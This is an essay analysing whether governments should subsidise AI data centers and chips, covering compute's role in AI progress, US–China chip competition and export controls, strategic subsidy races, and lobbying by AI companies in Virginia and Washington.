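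Whether progress comes from AI or from added compute also matters for Anthropic's own safety policy, which has a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

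Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend of earlier models, which Google attributed to more compute and to organizational investment. This is a developer's explanation of one result, and the two causes are hard to separate. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

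The evidence consistently shows that compute is one major input to AI progress among several, but it doesn't establish how much a given percentage increase in compute speeds up progress. Measuring that would require an experiment in which similar research teams received different amounts of compute, and no developer has published one.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with AI models that rivaled the best American ones at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. The Sling's *Should The Government Subsidize Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argued that this undermined the case for subsidies. DeepSeek used about 2,000 second-tier chips, while Meta was aiming for 600,000 top-tier ones. If clever engineering can replace that many chips, subsidizing more chips would waste public money and barely speed up AI.

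The cost figure is too narrow to support the argument, because it covers only the estimated price of renting chips for the final training run of one model, V3. DeepSeek's technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure. The Sling mentions an outside estimate that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips and that V3 cost up to $1.3 billion, but replies that nobody disputes the 2,000 chips used in training. If both chip counts are right, the final run used 4 percent of the company's chips, and the rest were available for experiments, other models and customers.

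The comparison with Meta is also between the chips used for one training run and a company's entire stock. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, is a better comparison. By The Sling's figures, DeepSeek's 2,000 chips could perform about four-fifths as many calculations per second as the 25,000 older chips that trained GPT-4. The figures assume a less precise number format for DeepSeek, so the true proportion is lower, but the difference in computing capacity is still much smaller than the number of chips suggests.

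Additional chips are still useful despite DeepSeek's success. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result by 90%, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, and a company with 100,000 can do what used to take a million. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so companies with more chips could use them too.

The Sling is right that better training methods can matter more than a subsidy. A subsidy that makes a training run 5 percent larger helps about as much as a method that needs 5 percent less compute. At the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated, developers improve their methods by that much every 17 days.

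### Whether safety research would speed up too

More chips could also help AI safety researchers, who use them to test models for dangerous behavior and to study how models work internally.

Gan's model can't show directly how much extra chips would help, because safety research in the model depends on the share of compute a developer gives it, not on the number of chips. Gan acknowledges this limitation. In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling that share makes safety research 1.5 times as fast.

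The table applies the same rule to the amount of safety compute instead of its share. It starts from Gan's split of 50 percent of compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, and adds 5 percent to total compute.

| Use of the extra compute | Capability research faster by | Safety research faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Same split as before | 2.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| All for capability research | 4.9 percent | None |
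| All for safety research | None | 21 percent |

Safety research gains so much in the last row because it starts with few chips, and the extra ones double its supply. With the usual split, safety research speeds up only half as much as capability research. The table leaves out any help that safety researchers get from working with better models.

Without conditions on the subsidy, most of the extra research compute would probably go to capabilities, since Anthropic gave safety about 6 percent of its research compute in July. According to IT之家, the company says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so this percentage understates the effort. But that also suggests safety researchers may need other things more than chips. If they lack skilled people, or time before the next model appears, cheaper chips will help them less than the last row of the table implies.

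A developer that receives chips reserved for safety can move the chips it already uses for safety to capability research. In Gan's race, when a rule makes every developer double its safety share to 10 percent, the developers also raise their capability share from 50 to 59 percent, which leaves less computing capacity for their customers. If a government gave the reserved chips to universities or public institutes instead, developers couldn't use them to free up their own chips, but the researchers there would still need access to the leading models, which the developers control.

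## Rival countries and the worldwide pace

A government that declines to subsidize AI infrastructure can't stop other governments from subsidizing theirs. The most common objection to restraint is that a rival would then move ahead, so AI would advance about as fast worldwide and the balance of power would worsen. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia used this argument against the proposed moratorium on AI data centers, saying it "simply means China is going to move quicker," according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

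For the objection to work against a step as small as withholding subsidies, three things have to be true:

1. China can get more chips if it wants them.
2. China adjusts its own effort to what the United States spends.
3. The American lead depends on subsidies.

The two halves of the objection are also in tension. If China is close behind, an American delay hardly changes the date when someone first builds a given AI system. If China is far behind, the United States is less likely to lose its lead, but slowing American companies then slows the frontier because they set the pace.

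### Whether China can get more chips

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

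Other counts differ because they measure different things. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 14 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters were in China in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes just over 5 percent of computing power to Chinese owners at the end of that year, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by then, using a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers treat as a unit of computing power. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

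China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and US export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

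Money has eased these limits only slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese state support for the industry since 2014, plus a package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. They think China has enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion and has 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

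Decisions in Washington and Beijing can change China's supply of AI chips much faster. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would have more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so this stockpile has about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's production for the year.

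### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, so they can use more computing power than is located in China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits.

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most chip shipments to Indonesia,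 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the U.S. government sees a high risk of smuggling.

Whether the rule works depends on enforcement. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, almost nine times the power capacity of the Horinger site. Since the rule came out, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. An American state's tax break could therefore lower a Chinese AI developer's computing costs, unless the state excluded such companies.

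Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and no H200 exports | 17 times | 5 times |

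Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that strict controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. If controls alone decided how quickly China's production grew, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China whether controls were strict or loose. If China's production depends mainly on other factors, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead.

### What China has done with its money

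China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan for data centers in its western provinces aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) in 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). By 2023, China had 633 large data centers.

Many of the program's data centers lacked customers. In July 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimated that running the program's data center clusters cost about 400 billion yuan ($55 billion) a year, compared with revenue of 150 billion yuan in 2021. Prices had fallen as supply grew, and vacancy rates remained high. The revenue figure predates the program, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall if revenue has since grown. Demand for AI may also have filled some of the space.

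China can have empty data centers and a shortage of AI chips at the same time, because a building with ordinary servers can't train a frontier model. A larger construction subsidy would do little for Chinese AI while advanced chips are scarce. If China got more chips, it could install them in the spare space without waiting for new buildings.

Beijing does not appear to be simply matching what Washington spends. Its support for chips and for data centers in western China began years before the American tax law of 2025. Its import policy has also favored local chip makers over getting the most computing power quickly. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44 percent in the first half of 2026, which China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes partly to American restrictions and partly to Beijing's promotion of local chips. Nvidia's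 share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 percent, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

China could still respond to American AI progress in other ways. A much better American model might persuade Beijing to accept foreign chips or spend more on its own. Chinese developers also learn from American research, so they might slow down if there were less of it. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is.

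### How much of the lead depends on subsidies

The American lead rests mainly on private money and export controls. Spending on computing by America's biggest technology companies in 2026 alone is more than three times the Chinese state support that Phillips-Robins and colleagues list since 2014. Chinese companies invest their own money too, but Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

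Suppose that, without subsidies, the United States had bought 6 percent less AI computing power since 2022, close to the largest effects estimated earlier. It would have 6.8 times as much as China instead of 7.2 times. Even if China had bought all the missing chips, the United States would still have 4.7 times as much.

Worldwide, new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, these gaps can be converted into time.

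| Situation in 2027 | US computing power compared with China's | Time China would need to reach the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group's estimate without stricter enforcement | 6 times | 23 months |
| The same, but with 6 percent less American computing power | 5.6 times | 22.5 months |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 32 months |

Losing the subsidies would shorten the United States' lead in computing power by about three weeks, while enforcing the chip controls would lengthen it by nine months. The gap between the two countries' best models is probably shorter than one would infer from these figures, because developers can copy published methods and spies can steal trained models. But a few weeks would decide which country is ahead only if the two were almost level.

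### A relative lead without a faster buildout

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, but they don't want AI infrastructure as a whole to grow faster. They seek "a shift in relative progress". They think that the countries that host AI data centers will strongly influence how AI develops, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents and silence critics.

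They still advise against subsidies, because they expect any project that can get power to earn enough without public money. India's tax holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt data center more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the owner would gain by opening a year sooner, but it commits India to the cost for two decades. They think faster approvals would probably cost India less. However, they see a plausible case for spending public money on equipment such as transformers if a lack of investment is limiting supply.

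Some of their recommendations fit the aim of a relative lead better than others. Chip export rules that favor allies could move computing power from one country to another without adding any. Faster permits and grid connections would help democracies compete with China, but they would also speed up the worldwide buildout wherever chips were idle for lack of power. A government that took the relative lead seriously would therefore rely more on export controls and security than on construction.

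### Projects that would move abroad

Some friendly countries could replace American data centers more easily than China could, because they can buy American chips. If a project moved to one of them, the United States would lose some control over it, but AI might advance just as fast. The objection that withholding subsidies changes nothing is therefore stronger for these countries than for China.

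The Gulf became less attractive for data centers in 2026. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. They also modeled how the war might affect a data center's value. The last column of the table combines their results with their estimate that typical state tax incentives add 3.4 percent to the value of an American data center.

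| War in the Gulf | Value in the UAE compared with the US | The same, if US states ended their incentives |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 3.5 percent higher | 7 percent higher |
| Six-month delay, moderate extra costs | 1.7 percent lower | 2 percent higher |
| One-year delay, larger extra costs | 7.8 percent lower | 5 percent lower |

In the middle case, ending the incentives would make the Emirates the better location, but most projects still might not move there. The Gulf states together generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total, and AI data centers worldwide may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Washington could also refuse to license the chips.

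Data centers could also go to Canada, Finland or India. The United States would rank behind all three if its projects took a year longer, so slow permits are a bigger reason to leave than losing a tax break. A move to one of these countries would worry American officials less than a move to the Gulf, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues want allies to host more data centers anyway.

### Why governments match each other's subsidies

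Each government can have a reason to subsidize AI even when the subsidies give no country an advantage. Suppose two countries are equally advanced in AI, and each can spend $5 billion on subsidies. If only one does, it gains a lead that it values at $8 billion, and the other counts falling behind as an $8 billion loss. If both do, they stay level.

| | B does not subsidize | B subsidizes |
|---|---|---|
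| A does not subsidize | Neither gains or loses | A loses $8 billion, B gains $3 billion |
| A subsidizes | A gains $3 billion, B loses $8 billion | Each loses $5 billion |

A does better by subsidizing, whether or not B does. If B doesn't subsidize, A gains $3 billion instead of nothing, and if B does, A loses $5 billion instead of $8 billion. B reasons the same way, so both subsidize and neither gets ahead. American states compete for data centers in much the same way.

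The example leaves out the effects of faster AI on both countries. If each subsidy added $1 billion of expected harm to each country, both governments would still choose to pay, and each country would be $7 billion worse off. If each subsidy instead brought each country $3 billion of benefits, such as earlier medical treatments, both would be $1 billion better off. Competition between governments is therefore wasteful only if faster AI is worth less than the subsidies cost.

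An agreement would save each government $5 billion, but each could still gain $3 billion by cheating while the other kept its word, so the penalty for cheating would have to exceed $3 billion. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries without approved AI safety rules could not import advanced chips. Governments would start with a registry of individual chips and random audits. An agreement on subsidies could also punish cheating with a ban on chip imports. The ban would work less well against a country that makes its own chips, and smuggling shows how hard it is to keep track of chips.

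Allies would probably find it easier to agree to limit subsidies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest an agreement to stop countries from undercutting each other's taxes on AI agents. Governments could extend it to tax breaks for data centers.

A chip shortage also changes the result. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). If A and B buy from the same suppliers, a subsidy lets one country outbid the other, so each still has a reason to match the other's subsidy, but the total number of chips stays the same. If export controls keep B from buying the chips, B's subsidy gives it no lead and A has nothing to match. The United States and China are closer to the second case, although China's subsidies for its own chip factories could eventually change that.

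A country with a large lead can also stay well ahead without matching a rival's subsidy. If country A has six times as much computing power as country B, and a subsidy raises B's by 6 percent, A still has about 5.7 times as much. This would offer little reassurance if developing AI that builds its own successors even a few weeks before a rival gave a country a permanent advantage. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether such AI would do that or have a more gradual effect.

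### Whether a larger lead allows more caution

Some people who worry about AI risk want the United States to extend its lead because a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to neglect safety. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and other supporters of strict chip controls argue that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too.

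How a country gains its lead affects how much time it has for caution. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous capability in 18 months and Chinese developers in 24. A subsidy that adds 5 percent to American computing power would bring the American date forward by about eight days, as calculated earlier. Chip controls that delayed China by six months would instead extend the American lead from six months to a year.

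| Policy | Earliest American date | Chinese date | Longest the US can wait and still be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Subsidy | Month 17.7 | Month 24 | 6.3 months |
| Chip controls | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |

The subsidy lengthens the American lead, but the world still has only 24 months before somebody reaches the capability. Chip controls give everyone up to six more months to prepare, if American developers use the time to wait. The subsidy does have some value for safety. Researchers could spend eight more days studying a nearly dangerous model, and they may learn more than they would in eight days with a weaker one. The United States would also have a little more margin if China turned out to be faster than expected.

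American developers also have to be willing to wait. Their closest competitors are often other American companies, and a subsidy open to all of them doesn't increase any one company's lead.

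## How lobbying shapes public support

AI companies compete for favorable decisions from legislatures and agencies, which decide what form public support takes and who qualifies for it. Much of what companies win makes them richer without giving anyone more chips. But they also lobby for faster permits and more electricity, which can bring new capacity online sooner.

### A few large winners

The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) reports that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit of Virginia's data center tax exemption in 2023, a figure from the state's legislative auditor. The institute campaigns for data centers to pay more tax. If the five companies had the same share in fiscal 2025, when operators saved $1.94 billion, they saved an average of about $320 million each. The exemption cost the public about $220 per Virginian that year, before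 counting the other taxes that data centers pay.

A company with $320 million a year at stake can justify spending $10 million on lobbyists if that raises its chance of keeping the exemption by four percentage points. Hiring a lobbyist isn't worthwhile for a resident with $220 at stake, and one more letter to a legislator hardly changes the odds. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning in 1965 to explain why small groups with a lot to gain often organize better than large groups whose members each lose a little.

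The exemption was also easy to overlook at first, because an early official estimate put its cost at $2.1 million a year, about 25 cents per resident. When Virginia renewed it in 2016, the state expected to give up $56.6 million in fiscal 2021. By fiscal 2025, the cost had reached about 900 times the original estimate. The exemption made up more than half of the state's spending on economic development over the ten years to fiscal 2024, although only 56 companies claimed it in 2025.

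None of this proves that lobbying created the exemption. Virginia's legislators had their own reasons to want data centers, above all the property tax that data centers pay to counties. But a company that saves hundreds of millions of dollars from a tax break has a strong reason to defend it, even if it would build just as much without the break.

### What OpenAI asked for

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to ask for different kinds of help for different parts of the AI supply chain. Partly for that reason, accounts of the letter (Lehane, 2025) later conflicted.

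| Kind of help | For data centers | For factories and the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for chip factories | Extend it to AI data centers | Extend it to makers of AI servers, chip supplies, transformers and transformer steel |
| Grants, cost sharing, loans and loan guarantees | No request | Help manufacturers produce more metals, chip inputs and grid equipment |
| Faster approvals | Standard permits for some campuses, quicker grid connections, shorter reviews on federal land | Quicker permits for power lines |

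The letter also proposed federal loans for power lines and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. It set a target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. In 2024, the United States added about half that, and China added 429 gigawatts.

Of OpenAI's requests, the tax credit would have been by far the most valuable for its own data centers. Stargate, the company's data center venture, planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity. At the current rate of 35 percent, the credit would be worth $175 billion if all of that spending qualified, though Lehane did not specify which costs should count.

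A credit covering 35 percent of the price of equipment could noticeably speed up AI. A company with a fixed budget could buy 54 percent more equipment. If its computing power doubles every six months, that would put it a little under four months ahead of schedule, compared with about two weeks for a 6 percent tax break. This assumes that suppliers could fill the extra orders without raising their prices.

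### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, nine days after the letter, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference in favor of a backstop, or guarantee, to help the company borrow for chips and data centers. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, Friar answered "Exactly," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

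Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point." Friar said the intended point was that government and private companies both had a part in expanding industrial capacity.

The next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place," according to a Reuters story carried by WMBD Radio. In the same post, he said the administration still wanted to make permits and power generation easier, which would help the companies build faster.

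Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also responded on November 6. He said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied for any, and had not sought them for data centers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). He added that a company that makes bad decisions should fail. SpaceDaily reported that Altman thought it might make sense for a government to build and own AI infrastructure, but that the government should then receive the profits.

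Altman's account of the loan guarantees fits the October letter, which requested them for manufacturing, but not Friar's answer at the conference. Altman also said taxpayers should not backstop private data centers, but a 35 percent tax credit would have made taxpayers pay about a third of the cost of such data centers even if the projects succeeded.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and the science office on November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She correctly noted that OpenAI wanted the chip credit to cover data centers. She also claimed that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act to support its commercial data centers. The October letter does not support this claim, because it mentions that law only in connection with manufacturing and raw materials.

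In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" to help companies that build AI infrastructure, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The request gives Warren's broader concern more support and is broad enough to include data centers, though it mentions loans and not guarantees. Warren had asked the administration whether it was planning any support and whether officials had discussed a backstop with AI companies. The White House never replied, and in January 2026 she sent further questions to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman.

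In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a bailout. He argues that the company gains more from the impression that the government would never let it collapse. Investors who believe this will lend more readily, and officials will hesitate to withdraw their support. Friar's remark damaged that impression because it forced the White House to publicly rule out a rescue.

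Leicht also gives reasons to doubt that the government would rescue OpenAI. The company employs far fewer people than the carmakers the government saved in 2009, other companies could use its data centers, and AI is unpopular with voters. The government might still act if OpenAI's failure threatened the many companies that have signed deals with it.

### What Washington has granted

Congress has not expanded the chip credit to cover data centers. In August 2026, Leddy described two bills to expand it, one to cover chipmaking materials and the other to cover chip factories in space. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years, according to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Their states have major Samsung and TSMC factories. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee.

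OpenAI got a guarantee for a data center project from a private company, Nvidia. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that the energy company SB Energy will build and own. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of losses on the value of the buildings, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, and SB Energy must first try to find another tenant or a buyer. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out.

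In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site and will get a stake in SB Energy. A federal guarantee for the same project would have added little computing capacity, since a private company was willing to provide one. The federal guarantee might still have saved OpenAI money or let it buy other companies' chips. But Nvidia can afford such guarantees partly because it profits from the chips used at the site, so a private guarantee may be harder to find for a power plant or a transformer factory.

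The Ohio project relies on the government in other ways. The campus is on federal land (The News International, *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support*, 2026). The government also controls the site's power, which Japan is paying for under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide who would get it (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also talked to Lutnick about the site. New power plants can add computing capacity, but once the government has arranged the power, lobbying for it only affects which company gets it.

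### The permitting law

The biggest recent win for data center developers is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up permits for power and infrastructure projects. President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Fortune's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) called it a major boost to the AI boom.

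The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the law as a way to make development faster and more predictable (Washington, 2026, *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness*). In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had also asked for faster environmental reviews and endorsed another permitting bill, the SPEED Act. But the law can't be attributed to AI companies alone, because developers of wind, solar and gas projects also stand to gain from it.

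Environmental groups attacked the permitting bill because they expected it to help developers build data centers powered by gas. Critics called it a "massive giveaway" to the industry, according to *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center* (Chow, 2026). The Senate passed it 62 to 33, with support from 15 Democrats.

The Senate's version would also require federal regulators to make large data centers cover the cost of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, expects data centers to pay about $55 billion toward power lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under the previous rules.

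Developers could still come out ahead. If companies connect 100 gigawatts of data centers over those ten years, the additional $35 billion comes to $35 million for each 100 megawatts. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a data center that size about $550 million, so the law would pay for itself if it saved the average project a little more than three weeks.

BAAJA could therefore raise more money from AI companies than before and still speed up AI. A taxpayer who objects to subsidies might welcome this, but someone who wants slower AI progress would have reason to oppose it.

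### How Virginia's exemption lasted

Virginia's exemption has survived partly because the state keeps extending it. It now runs until 2035, but in 2023 the legislature offered some companies longer terms. The legislature designed these terms for Amazon, which had announced plans to invest $35 billion in Virginia by 2040, but other companies can also qualify. A company that invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs can keep the exemption until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050.

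Only the largest companies can meet these conditions, and the extra years probably do little to increase investment today. At a 6 percent annual discount rate, a dollar saved in 2045 was worth about 28 cents to a company in 2023, but the state will still give up the full dollar. Zwick and Mahon found that companies also tend to ignore savings in later years. The long extension mostly covers servers that nobody will buy for many years, though it may help Virginia attract a campus that would otherwise go to another state, because it protects the owner from changes by a future legislature.

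The exemption came close to ending in 2026, when the state Senate voted to end it from 2027. Legislators expected this to raise more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years, and senators planned to spend the state's part on public employees' pay, health care and child care. Naming these uses gave other groups a reason to lobby against the exemption, because particular workers now stood to get a raise from money that had previously been an abstract loss of $220 per resident.

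The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption through 2035 but require data centers to use cleaner energy. It did not count on any new revenue from this plan. The disagreement delayed the budget for months, until a few days before a government shutdown would have begun on July 1.

The final deal kept the exemption, left out the clean energy rule, and added a temporary tax on data centers' electricity. It also set up a way to enforce noise limits and ordered a legislative study of data center taxes before the 2027 session. The companies kept most of their savings but will have to defend the exemption again when the study comes out.

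### Secrecy and payments to towns

Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements before they learn which company wants to build a data center. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington studied 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers and found in 2025 that 25 had signed one. Companies say they need secrecy to keep landowners from raising prices and competitors from learning their plans.

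Both concerns are reasonable early in a project, but secrecy also weakens the public's position in negotiations over tax breaks. If a county doesn't know what other counties have offered, it can't tell whether the company has a better alternative. Residents may hear about a project only when the council is ready to vote, which leaves them little time to organize. A confidentiality agreement that ended before the council voted on any tax break would protect the land purchase and still let residents judge the deal.

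Developers also pay towns that might otherwise refuse them. In 2025, the board of Saline Township in Michigan rejected a rezoning request for a Stargate data center of more than a gigawatt. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township agreed to a settlement that allowed construction and provided about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland preservation and other community projects.

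That is a lot of money for a township with fewer than 3,000 residents, but it is less than 0.03 percent of what such a data center costs. If the losses in Carnegie's model grow in proportion to a project's size, a one-gigawatt data center loses about $15 million per day of delay. A developer can therefore afford to pay a town many times more than Saline Township received if the payment avoids even a few weeks in court.

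These payments are the reverse of a subsidy, because the company pays the public, but they can still bring chips online sooner. They also help the town's residents more directly than a state tax break does, though people in the next town may get the noise and traffic without any of the money.

### Tax breaks in low-income zones

Congress is divided over whether data centers should benefit from Opportunity Zones, low-income areas where investors get federal tax breaks. An investor who puts capital gains into a zone and keeps the money there for at least ten years pays no federal tax on the investment's growth. If $100 million grows to $250 million, the investor saves about $36 million at the top rate of 23.8 percent.

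The 2025 tax law made the Opportunity Zone program permanent, and governors nominate areas for a new set of zones that begins in January 2027. Developers therefore have a reason to lobby governors as well as Congress. A governor who nominates the site of a planned data center may give investors a tax break for a project that was already going ahead.

The argument for excluding data centers from the tax break is that they employ few people after construction, so residents of a poor area may gain little from it. Data centers can also bring property tax to places with few other large taxpayers, which is the argument for including them.

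The effect on AI progress depends largely on who is investing. A hyperscaler that pays for a data center from ordinary profits usually has no capital gains to put into a zone, while a smaller developer may use the tax break to attract outside investors. If those investors would have financed a data center a few miles away without the tax break, the zone moves the project but adds no chips.

### Money in elections, and votes against data centers

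Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Federal disclosures list the subjects companies lobby on, but not how much they spend on each. Meta's total, for example, also covers privacy, children's safety and competition law.

AI companies and their investors are spending far more on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards.

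Most of this election money is meant to influence how strictly AI is regulated and whether states or the federal government should do it, so not all of it is spending to win subsidies. Anthropic's donation shows that the industry is split over regulation, although developers on both sides want more electricity and chips.

Opponents of data centers have less money but have done well when residents vote. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, most of which would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents'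 concerns.

Olson's reasoning helps explain why opponents do better in towns than in state capitals. A state tax break costs each resident a little, but a nearby data center can seriously harm a few households, which then have as much reason to organize as the company does. That difference may help explain why few states cut their tax breaks in 2026.

The local votes could also affect AI progress more than repealing a tax break would. A company can still build after losing a 6 percent tax exemption, but if a town rejects its site, it has to start again somewhere else. If enough towns do this, developers will lobby harder for federal land and for laws that limit local control.

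### Extra capacity or windfalls

The results so far suggest that AI companies find it easier to keep an old tax break than to win a large new one. Virginia kept its exemption despite a serious attempt to end it, but OpenAI's request for a data center tax credit has made no progress. Much of the money from existing tax breaks goes to projects that companies would have built anyway. The credit would have been more likely to add capacity because it was much larger.

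Companies have also had some success in getting faster permits and grid connections, which probably speed up AI more than subsidies do. These cost the government little, so they attract less criticism from people who object to wasteful spending. But some of these requests would only move AI projects ahead of others. For example, in its letter, OpenAI proposed a fast track that would let simple AI infrastructure projects "skip the line" for grid connections.

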